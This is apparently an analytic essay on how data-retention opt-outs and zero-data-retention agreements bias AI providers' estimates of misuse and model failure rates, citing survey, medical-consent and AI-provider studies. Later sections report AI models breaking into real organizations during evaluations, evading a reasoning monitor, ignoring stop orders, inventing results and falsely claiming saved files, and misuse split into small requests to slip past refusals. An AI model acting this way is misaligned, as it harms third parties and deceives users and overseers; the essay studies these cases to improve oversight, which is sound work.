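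The COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually good test of survey bias, because US health authorities had an independent count of vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook ran the largest, which collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more informative than a random sample of ten people, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses but recruited participants much more carefully. It was about 4 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

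The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because people without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated and much less likely to be in the survey, and its operators did not adjust for education. Some of the error was therefore of the missing-at-random kind, which that adjustment could have corrected.

The AI provider in the example sees 80% of its conversations, while the Facebook survey reached roughly one US adult in 1,000 each week. The middle term of Meng's formula is about 0.5 for the provider and 32 for the survey, so the same data defect correlation would cause some 60 times more error in the survey. Meng also compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey that only 60% of people answer. He calculates that the large dataset is more trustworthy unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the small survey's, or 13 times if the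 dataset covers only 50%. High coverage is therefore a reasonable defense, but it weakens with every customer who opts out, and it doesn't help with a product such as a coding agent if most of that product's heavy users are under ZDR.

The survey's operators disputed this verdict in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to catch sudden changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if the bias stays about the same. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on one of its worst days in March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The same dataset can therefore be equivalent to a random sample of ten people or of thousands, depending on the question.

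This is a fair point about rankings but less convincing about trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the survey's estimates closely tracked the official ones over time in nearly every state, but the share of people who have ever had a vaccine can only go up, so any reasonable survey would show the same trend. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which made the rollout look faster than it was. An AI provider that wants to know whether failures fell by 20% this year needs a much steadier bias than that, in a period when both customers and providers were changing their retention arrangements.

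Published failure rates for AI systems already have this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They found that GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web in order to do a sum, about 35 times per 100,000 responses. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so opting out of training removes a person's records from this data. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered traffic, which would not include a bank's deleted test folder.

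*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, tested how well a substitute dataset can estimate failure rates. It used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the final replies with newer OpenAI models, counted 19 kinds of bad behavior, and compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT use. The estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, which is better than one might expect from volunteers' chats that were two to three years old. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The study can't separate the effect of volunteering from the effect of the data's age, because hardly anyone was using agents when the WildChat data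 was collected.

### When opt-outs do little damage

Many people opt out on principle and use AI in much the same way as everyone else. Their absence makes the provider's estimate of the failure rate somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it. With 8,000 failures on record, the loss of precision matters little.

A comparison between two models can also remain accurate when records are missing. Suppose a provider can't see 20% of the conversations with either its old model or its new one, and the unseen conversations have five times the observed failure rate for both. The old model's observed rate is 1 per 10,000 and the new one's is 0.8. The true rates are 1.8 and 1.44, so the new model's failure rate is 20% lower in both the observed data and reality. This depends on the missing share being equal, as Groves and Couper stress for comparisons between groups in surveys. If 40% of the new model's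 conversations were under ZDR, its true rate would be 2.08, about 16% higher than the old model's, although its observed rate would still be 20% lower.

Opt-outs do the least damage when the provider only wants to discover that a type of failure exists. If a failure occurs in a share r of conversations, the chance of at least one case among n stored conversations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

As Sheahan and Carroll note, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly appear at least once in 80 million stored conversations. If it were ten times rarer in the stored conversations than the provider assumed, there would still be a 55% chance that they contained at least one case. An error that large makes an estimated failure rate useless for most purposes, but a search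 for an example of the failure may well still succeed.

People looking for new failures often don't want a representative sample. OpenAI uses AI models to review conversations in which the user seems to become unhappier and check whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. It only includes users whose settings allow this. ChatGPT is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in these conversations as in others, so they are useful for finding unknown problems, but a failure rate based on them would be too high.

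If a check of n random conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, applies it to the risk that the system overlooks a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, so finding no cases would put the limit at 0.5%. But all 600 came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the study gives no estimate for users who hadn't.

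The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the group that supplied the sample, and the sample can't reveal failures that occur only outside that group. If an agent mishandles a payment format that only banks use, and all the banks are under zero data retention (ZDR), the expected number of cases in the provider's records is zero, no matter how many conversations it stores.

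## Which users and organizations opt out

The error in a failure rate depends on how people who withhold their data differ from people who share it. These differences are hard to study because researchers usually know very little about the people who withhold it. The best evidence comes from medicine, where ethics boards sometimes let researchers use records without each patient's written consent. The researchers can then compare patients who agree to join a study with patients who don't.

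### Patients who share their records

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, compared patients who did and didn't consent to a study at a veterans' hospital in Durham, North Carolina. They had permission to read the charts of everyone who came for a first prostate biopsy. The hospital also asked these patients for written consent to a separate study that involved a blood sample and a questionnaire, and 1,238 of the 2,202 consented. The biopsies found cancer in 58% of the patients who consented and 69% of those who didn't. Data from only the consenting patients would have understated the cancer rate for the whole group, which was 63%.

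The hospital approached patients who were still waiting for a biopsy, so nobody can have refused because of the result. The known differences between the groups, such as age and blood-test results, didn't explain the gap either. The odds of cancer were 39% lower among consenting patients before Zheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences and 59% lower afterwards. This resembles the earlier example of the banks with tangled computer systems, where records are missing not at random although nobody is hiding a failure. (Giving blood is a bigger request than sharing a chart, so the gap might be smaller if researchers asked only for the chart.)

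The patients who consented in Durham were healthier, but some other studies have found the opposite. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for access to their records. About 67% of the 161,604 eligible patients agreed, with rates in individual studies from 37% to 93%. Six of the studies compared the health of participants and non-participants, and all six found differences. Participants had more illness or disability in two, less disability in two, and a mixed pattern in the other two. The way researchers recruit patients can also affect who takes part. In a Canadian stroke registry, participants were at first younger than non-participants. After the registry changed its recruitment strategy, the age difference disappeared, but women became less likely than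 men to take part.

A single consent form can also cause both overestimates and underestimates. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 hospital patients in Switzerland, found that 64% had not consented to research use of their data. Those who had consented were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. A researcher who used only their records would overestimate how common heart disease is and underestimate how common drug problems are. Patients with dementia may be unable to consent, and patients who use drugs may want to keep their records private. Opt-outs from an AI product could similarly make one kind of failure look too common and another too rare.

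### The effect of defaults

Under an opt-out rule, a company collects data from everyone who doesn't object, including people who never make a choice. An opt-in rule limits collection to people who agree, so it excludes those who never choose, and there can be a lot of them.

*Ethical issues in implementation research* compares two studies that asked patients for access to their records. In the American study, 67% agreed, 25% refused and 8% didn't answer. In the British study, 61% agreed, 7% refused and 32% didn't answer. Both studies were opt-in, so the researchers got access to similar shares of patients' records in the two countries. If the studies had been opt-out and the same patients had not answered, the researchers would have had access to the records of 75% of the American patients and 93% of the British patients.

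The same article describes a trial that randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out recruitment for a study of angina, a type of chest pain. Under opt-in, 38% came to the clinic, compared with 50% under opt-out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, so opt-in recruitment had apparently missed some of the sicker patients.

In an invented AI example, three groups of users differ in how often the model fails them, and everyone uses it equally often:

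| Group | Share of users | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Opt-in data | Opt-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to share when asked | 10% | 1 | Included | Included |
| Never touch the setting | 80% | 2 | Missing | Included |
| Object to sharing | 10% | 4 | Missing | Missing |

The true rate is 2.1 failures per 10,000. Opt-in data gives a rate of 1, which is 52% too low, and opt-out data gives about 1.9, which is 10% too low. A provider that switched from opt-in to opt-out would see its measured failure rate almost double without any change in the model.

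Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). It now uses them unless the user opts out, according to *Position* (2025), which compares providers' policies. Measured failures in the chats available for training should therefore jump or drop at that date. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) analyzed the terms of six AI services and found that every provider except Google explicitly said it would train on users' inputs and outputs, and that opting out was the only choice those providers gave users.

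Opt-out raises a privacy objection because most of the extra data comes from people who never agreed to share it, and some of them may not know they are sharing anything. In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) ran an experiment with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track a visitor. During ordinary browsing, closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. Many participants thought closing it meant rejecting cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance. Hiding the "reject" option behind extra clicks cut rejections substantially, while changing the colors or order of the buttons did little.

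Lin estimates that when each site has its own cookie banner, users would be best off with all the options clearly visible and closing the banner counted as acceptance, because most people accept cookies when nobody steers them. A single choice in the browser would be better still, since people wouldn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. But many chatbot conversations are more personal than cookies, so people might want a different default for them.

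### Who puts a higher price on their data

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) tested how the framing of a request affects who shares data. They asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their posts, likes, friend lists and other data with researchers and advertisers. Each participant had a 2% chance of actually making one of the exchanges, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

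Each participant saw a list of prices for sharing their data. At each price, "yes, share" was already selected for some participants, "no" for others, and neither for the rest. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. People asked for about 22% more when the default was "no" than when it was "yes", and about 37% less when they saw the lower prices. Some refused to share at any price, most often when asked for their friend lists.

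The default affected people who valued their data highly about as much as those who didn't. The price range had a stronger effect on people who already put a low value on their data, who were more often younger, poorer and less educated. A company that used low prices and a preselected "yes" would collect the most data, but these groups would be overrepresented in it. At a typical price, switching to the least biased of the six designs removed nearly 5% of the demographic imbalance for every 1% of the data the company gave up. Lin and Strulov-Shlain present this as a demonstration of the trade-off and don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere.

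In the Swiss hospital data, older and better-off patients were more likely to consent, so AI providers can't assume that they are mostly missing older, richer and better-educated users. People may be willing to share a medical record with a hospital's researchers but not a list of friends with advertisers. To learn who opts out of sharing conversations with an AI company, a provider probably has to study that choice directly.

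### When opt-outs make the remaining data look better

In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied what happened when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and required websites to ask for consent to tracking. They used data from a company that tracked visitors across many travel websites, and compared the change in major European countries with the change in countries the law didn't cover. The number of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, fell by about 12.5%. But the people who remained were easier to follow, as the share of identifiers that appeared repeatedly on a site rose by 8%.

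One explanation is that occasional visitors trust a website less and refuse consent more often, which leaves the regulars. The other is that privacy-conscious people had already been deleting or blocking cookies, so each of their visits looked like a new person. Suppose four people each visit a site twice, and one of them deletes her cookies in between. The tracking company records five visitors, three of whom come back, a return rate of 60%. If she then opts out, it records three visitors and a return rate of 100%. The number of visitors has dropped by two, although only one person has left, and the return rate has risen without anyone behaving differently on the site.

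Advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, which Aridor and colleagues find more consistent with the cookie-deletion explanation. The company's software also got no worse at predicting who would buy something, but this could be tested only on people who were still in the data. A classifier for detecting AI failures could pass a similar test and still work poorly on the conversations of people who have opted out.

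### Chatbot users

Two very small studies of students provide direct evidence on why chatbot users opt out. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four students opted out of training, some because it was an easy way to protect their information. Another student said they would opt out but decided to keep sharing after reading the description of the setting, which matched ChatGPT's. One student kept sharing because they had already removed most of the sensitive details. That conversation would still be in the provider's data, but perhaps without the details an investigator would need.

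Some people hide particular conversations instead of a whole account. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students mentioned using temporary chats before the study, two mentioned deleting chat histories, and two mentioned opting out of training. The choice affects selection bias because someone who uses a temporary chat only for a medical question or a work secret removes just those conversations, while someone who opts out on principle removes routine ones too. When only the sensitive conversations are missing, the provider may wrongly believe it has a fairly complete record of that person's use.

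### Who is missing from studies of AI use

The best-known study of ChatGPT use, *How People Use ChatGPT*, comes from OpenAI and outside economists. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues analyzed more than a million messages and call their sample "representative". According to Sherwood News, the messages came from logged-in adults who had not opted out of training. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, adds that it covered consumer subscriptions but not business ones. The sample can therefore represent only those users. It may be good enough to show how many people ask for help with writing, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how often ChatGPT fails, because it excludes business users, such as a bank's employees, and the most privacy-conscious consumers.

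OpenAI also publishes regular usage data under the name Signals. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI reports on organizations separately. The notes to a version that runs to December 2025 describe a sample of 1.8 million conversations. OpenAI excluded people who had opted out of training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions are understandable for a study of ordinary use, but leaving out banned accounts would be a serious problem for a study of misuse, because it removes many of the people OpenAI has already caught misusing its products.

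Anthropic (2026) publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The June edition covers chat, the coding agent Claude Code, an agent called Cowork, and API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out API traffic that reaches Claude through another company's cloud platform. The January edition used transcripts from Anthropic's chat product and its own API. The notes to some of the figures, which MarketNews reposted, list only the Free, Pro and Max chat plans.

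The June report also includes a survey of about 9,700 users. Anthropic says the survey isn't representative of the general population, partly because some people are more likely to complete a survey and because it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. If so, a provider can't reliably tell who its users are from what they ask, which makes it harder to compare people who share data with similar people who don't.

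Researchers outside the companies usually depend on volunteers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses the chat histories of 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded beginners. The volunteers also don't look much like the typical ChatGPT user. About 61% were men and 19% were aged 18 to 24, while in OpenAI's study, women wrote more than half of the messages by July 2025 and adults under 26 wrote about half, according to Sherwood News. The comparison is rough because one study counts people and the other counts messages, and OpenAI guessed gender from first names.

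*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws 37,845 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' chats described earlier. WildChat has a different bias because it compensated volunteers with free access to a chatbot. Lin and Strulov-Shlain's results suggest that a modest payment attracts people who place a low value on their data. A lawyer working on a confidential contract has little reason to accept the offer, particularly if her firm already pays for a chatbot.

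### Are ZDR customers safer?

In an organization, one administrator or legal department may decide for thousands of employees. If a bank has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement for its coding agent, the provider loses every employee's agent sessions, including those of employees who would happily share them. Whether these sessions are missing from the data therefore depends more on the bank's reasons for wanting ZDR than on its employees' attitudes to privacy.

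The obvious reason for banks, hospitals and law firms to opt out is that they hold confidential information about their clients and patients. This is unrelated to how often a model fails, but these organizations also do different work from a typical customer. Comparing them with similar organizations that still share data may not reduce the selection bias much, because the banks without zero data retention (ZDR) may be small ones with no legal department to ask for it.

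The best argument that ZDR customers are lower risk is that the provider has to approve them. An approved customer is a known organization that could lose its contract, and it may well have its own security team. Someone who wants to commit fraud or write malware would presumably avoid identifying themselves to the provider. Approved customers therefore probably engage in less deliberate misuse per request than anonymous consumer accounts.

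The argument is much weaker for misbehavior. Even if an approval process examines a company's business, it can't make the model more reliable on that company's systems. ZDR is also available for Claude Code, which gives the model more freedom than the ordinary chat product. Anthropic's June report rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each session leaves to Claude's judgment, and Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. A blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. With fewer human turns, a person has fewer chances to notice that something is going wrong.

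Failures at ZDR customers may also do more damage, because a bank or a hospital can give an agent access to payment systems or patient records. If agents failed in 10 of every 10,000 sessions at ordinary businesses, at an average cost of $200 per failure, the expected cost per 10,000 sessions would be $2,000. If they failed half as often at ZDR customers, but at an average cost of $2,000 per failure, the expected cost would be $10,000. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right, since ZDR customers can have fewer failures and still suffer more harm.

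The effect of zero data retention (ZDR) also depends on which kinds of traffic it covers. Suppose agents produced a tenth of a provider's traffic, and half of that agent traffic was under ZDR but no other traffic was. The provider would have no stored conversations for half of its agent traffic, but the gap would look minor because ZDR would cover only 5% of traffic overall.

Some people opt out to conceal what they are doing, but deleting a chat or running an open-weight model at home is easier than getting a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Someone who steals a ZDR customer's API key, however, gets the customer's privacy terms without going through the approval process. The provider may notice a sudden rise in use, but it can't go back and read the thief's requests. The customer may log its own software's requests, but those logs won't include anything the thief sends from another computer.

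## Misuse and model misbehavior that go unseen

Some failures can be detected from a single request, but others can be detected only by comparing many requests, knowing something about the world outside the conversation, or following the same user for weeks or months. Opting out of storage affects the detection of these kinds of failure very differently.

If an employee at the bank from the earlier examples asks a chatbot to write a virus, that single request reveals the misuse. If he researches a wealthy client through dozens of small questions about her address, travel plans and alarm system, only someone who sees the questions together will be suspicious. An email telling a client that an account number has changed can read the same whether it is routine or fraudulent. A lonely client may come to depend on a customer-service chatbot that never writes an objectionable sentence.

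Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's software can still catch the request for a virus because it checks each request as it arrives. The other three cases are harder to catch.

### Attacks made of ordinary requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations in fields such as education, energy, health care and government. They took student records in bulk from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

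The group divided its work into parallel streams. One looked for unknown flaws in security products, another mapped the networks of foreign governments, and another wrote malware. On a schedule, 13 AI agents downloaded public material, including US military documents and contract notices. Security firms also routinely look for flaws in security products, and journalists and academics also download military documents. The group was trying to break into government organizations that used the products it was studying, but an investigator would have to see both streams to make that connection.

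A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to link requests from the same customer. Suppose a provider has a million customers. In a given month, 1% ask about flaws in a security product, 1% ask which of a government office's computers are reachable from the internet, and 1% ask how to copy a very large database. Each question comes from 10,000 customers, too many to investigate. If the questions were unrelated, only about one innocent customer would ask all three. But some security consultants ask all three as part of their work, so the real number might be a few hundred, which a team of investigators can still look into.

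Checks on single requests work best against people who ask openly. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building surveillance tools, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. (This was one operator, and Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller tasks.)

In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane". The manager also had Claude help write briefings to his director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who reads one of those briefings can see what the price quotes were for. But if no classifier flags the briefing when it arrives, and the provider stores nothing,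 nobody can review it later.

Once investigators understand a pattern, they can often turn it into a check that runs on each new request, and Anthropic says it did this after many of its investigations. The check also runs on requests from customers with ZDR, so they benefit from what the provider learned by reading other customers' records. This arrangement is reasonable while ZDR customers are a minority, but it would work less well if nearly everyone opted out, because the provider would have few records of attacks to learn from.

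### Stolen keys and multiple accounts

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. In one theft, the attacker took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the provider.

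A stolen key makes the thief's requests look like its owner's. If the bank normally sends 100,000 requests a day and a thief with its key adds 3,000, the 3% increase is well within ordinary variation. The text of the thief's requests would reveal much more, since a bank has little reason to probe a political party's website. Under ZDR, the provider has only the increase in volume and any classifier results it keeps.

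The bank is in a better position to notice. If it logged 100,000 requests and the provider billed it for 103,000, somebody else is using the key. Checking this doesn't require stored conversations, but someone at the bank has to compare the numbers.

Even the 30 days for which API data is usually stored may not cover a campaign as long as the activist's. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

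Spreading work over several accounts has a similar effect. A man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to run an automated fake-news operation that produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting an opposition party. If he spread the work evenly, each account produced about 52 headlines and ten stories, which could pass for the output of an enthusiastic amateur. His program requested the same batch every time (15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions), so the accounts closely resembled one another, but someone would have had to compare them to notice.

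Besides text, Anthropic uses metadata (the technical and account details that surround a request) to find networks of fraudulent accounts, and a provider can keep some of this metadata under ZDR. Metadata can show that 29 accounts probably belong to one person, but it is much less useful for deciding whether that person is writing fake news or running a small marketing agency. Newer systems try to address this problem by linking requests in storage the customer controls.

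### When the conversation looks innocent

Even a complete record sometimes fails to reveal misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake personas talking with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any exchange. To recognize it, an investigator had to know how the studio advertised the apps.

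Anthropic needed an outside tip to detect a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, because most of the user's texts looked like the work of a local journalist. The tip came from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic then found that the user had also drafted employment contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. It could find these contracts only because it had records of the user's activity.

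Anthropic's most direct evidence about ZDR comes from a biology case. In May 2026, one of its classifiers blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. According to Anthropic, the platform used a ZDR service to hide content. Its developers also used Claude through accounts without ZDR, which may be why Anthropic can describe their work in such detail. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners.

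This weakens the argument that ZDR customers are low-risk because the provider has approved them. When a company resells access to a model or builds its own service on it, the provider learns little about that company's users by approving the company. However, the classifier blocked the original request without needing stored history, and Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

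Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires, among other things, the "rudimentary observability provided by data retention". It had started requiring retention for its most capable models three months earlier, so it had a policy to defend. It also chose these cases because they were notable, and readers can't tell from a provider's report on the operations it caught how many it missed, with or without retention. In these cases, investigators did use activity spread over weeks and accounts. In one search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

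The same report gives customers a good reason to want less storage, because monitoring that detects misuse can also expose the secrets of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Anthropic's investigators found internal code and working passwords from several large companies in those requests. Moonshot's customers had never chosen to share anything with Anthropic.

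### What users post about misbehaving agents

People who misuse a model try to hide it, but users whose model misbehaves sometimes complain in public. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected such complaints from X (formerly Twitter) in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers want. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, which is either covert or in pursuit of such goals but not both, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

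Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting either scheming or shock, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. An inexpensive language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read those, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

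The scoring seems to have been about as reliable as human judgment. On 52 test posts, agreement was 0.70 between two experts and 0.77 between the model and their joint verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement. But about 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behavior. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a human maintainer turned the change down, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

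The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. The rise could still come from more people using agents, more capable agents, or users documenting incidents better. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because they don't know how many times a model could have schemed and didn't.

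They also describe who is likely to be missing. People on X are more likely than the average user to be technology professionals or AI enthusiasts. Less technical users may not notice unusual behavior, and people are more likely to post about dramatic behavior than dull behavior. Most importantly for the study of opt-outs, professional developers may be unable to share confidential transcripts.

A programmer at a bank who watches an agent ignore her order to stop can't post a screenshot if it shows the bank's code. If the bank has zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has no record of the session either. Confidentiality removes the same organizations from both the provider's logs and the posts on X, so the two sources aren't independent. A provider that sees few failures at banks therefore shouldn't treat the small number of online complaints from bank employees as confirmation that such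 failures are rare.

Public posts also cover only what a user can see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many agents that broke rules or invented results, but no clear case of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. The 698 incidents are good evidence that the behaviors they record occur in real use, but they can't be used to tell which behaviors are most common.

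### Intrusions found in old transcripts

The best-documented cases of misbehavior that nobody noticed come from Anthropic's own tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations.

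All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking passwords and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognized that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and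 the model used passwords from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic defenses had removed the package, but that hadn't led anyone to the model. Anthropic found the incidents in transcripts it had kept, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest of the incidents dated from April, so the July search would have missed them if Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, as it normally does with API data.

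A small sample probably would have missed all three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept a random sample of 1,000 runs, the chance that it contained at least one of the six would have been about 4%.

The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

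The transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, its researchers reran the models from partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 generally continued its attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the first three incidents partly to reckless models that interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The researchers could not have run that experiment with only a classifier score or a one-line alert.

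Stored records don't guarantee detection, however. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Checks that block actions as they happen did better. The classifiers on a later public model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three incidents from the July report. Preventing incidents may therefore require less stored data than discovering them, although Anthropic needed the stored transcripts to learn which of its checks would have worked.

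AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem but noticed it much sooner. Its *Incident Report* states that the institute identified unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a routine test. The model was Claude Mythos 5, and this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 such actions in 122 attempts between July 25 and 28. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The institute disclosed the incident on August 4, about a week later.

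These were the testers' own records, so reading them did not intrude on any customer's privacy. A bank with zero data retention (ZDR) could search its own agents' logs in the same way, if it had kept them. But it would also have to think of looking, and even Anthropic, which has specialist staff, did so only after another company's announcement.

### Quiet failures

A wrong answer that looks right may leave no evidence except the answer itself, unlike a deleted folder or a break-in, which leaves traces that someone can find. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an AI system reported how a trading strategy would have performed on past data, including profits and dates, although it had never run the test. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved some files and confirmed this twice when the user asked, but it hadn't saved them. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's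 company xAI, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. All of these users eventually found out, but users who never find out can't post about what happened.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 obvious errors and 1,000 plausible ones. Users notice 90% of the obvious errors and 5% of the plausible ones, and they report one in ten of those they notice. The provider receives 90 reports of obvious errors and five of plausible ones, so obvious errors look 18 times as common. The provider would naturally fix the obvious errors first, and reports would then fall from 95 to five even though half of the errors remained.

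Stored conversations can help a provider find some of these errors later. If a model leaves a clause out of its summary of a contract, and the contract is part of the request, the provider can run a better model over the old conversations a year later (if it still has them) and count the omissions. If the model gives the wrong opening hours for a branch of the bank, the record may contain nothing to check the answer against. ZDR prevents the later check of the summaries but makes less difference to the opening hours, because the provider probably wouldn't have caught the error anyway.

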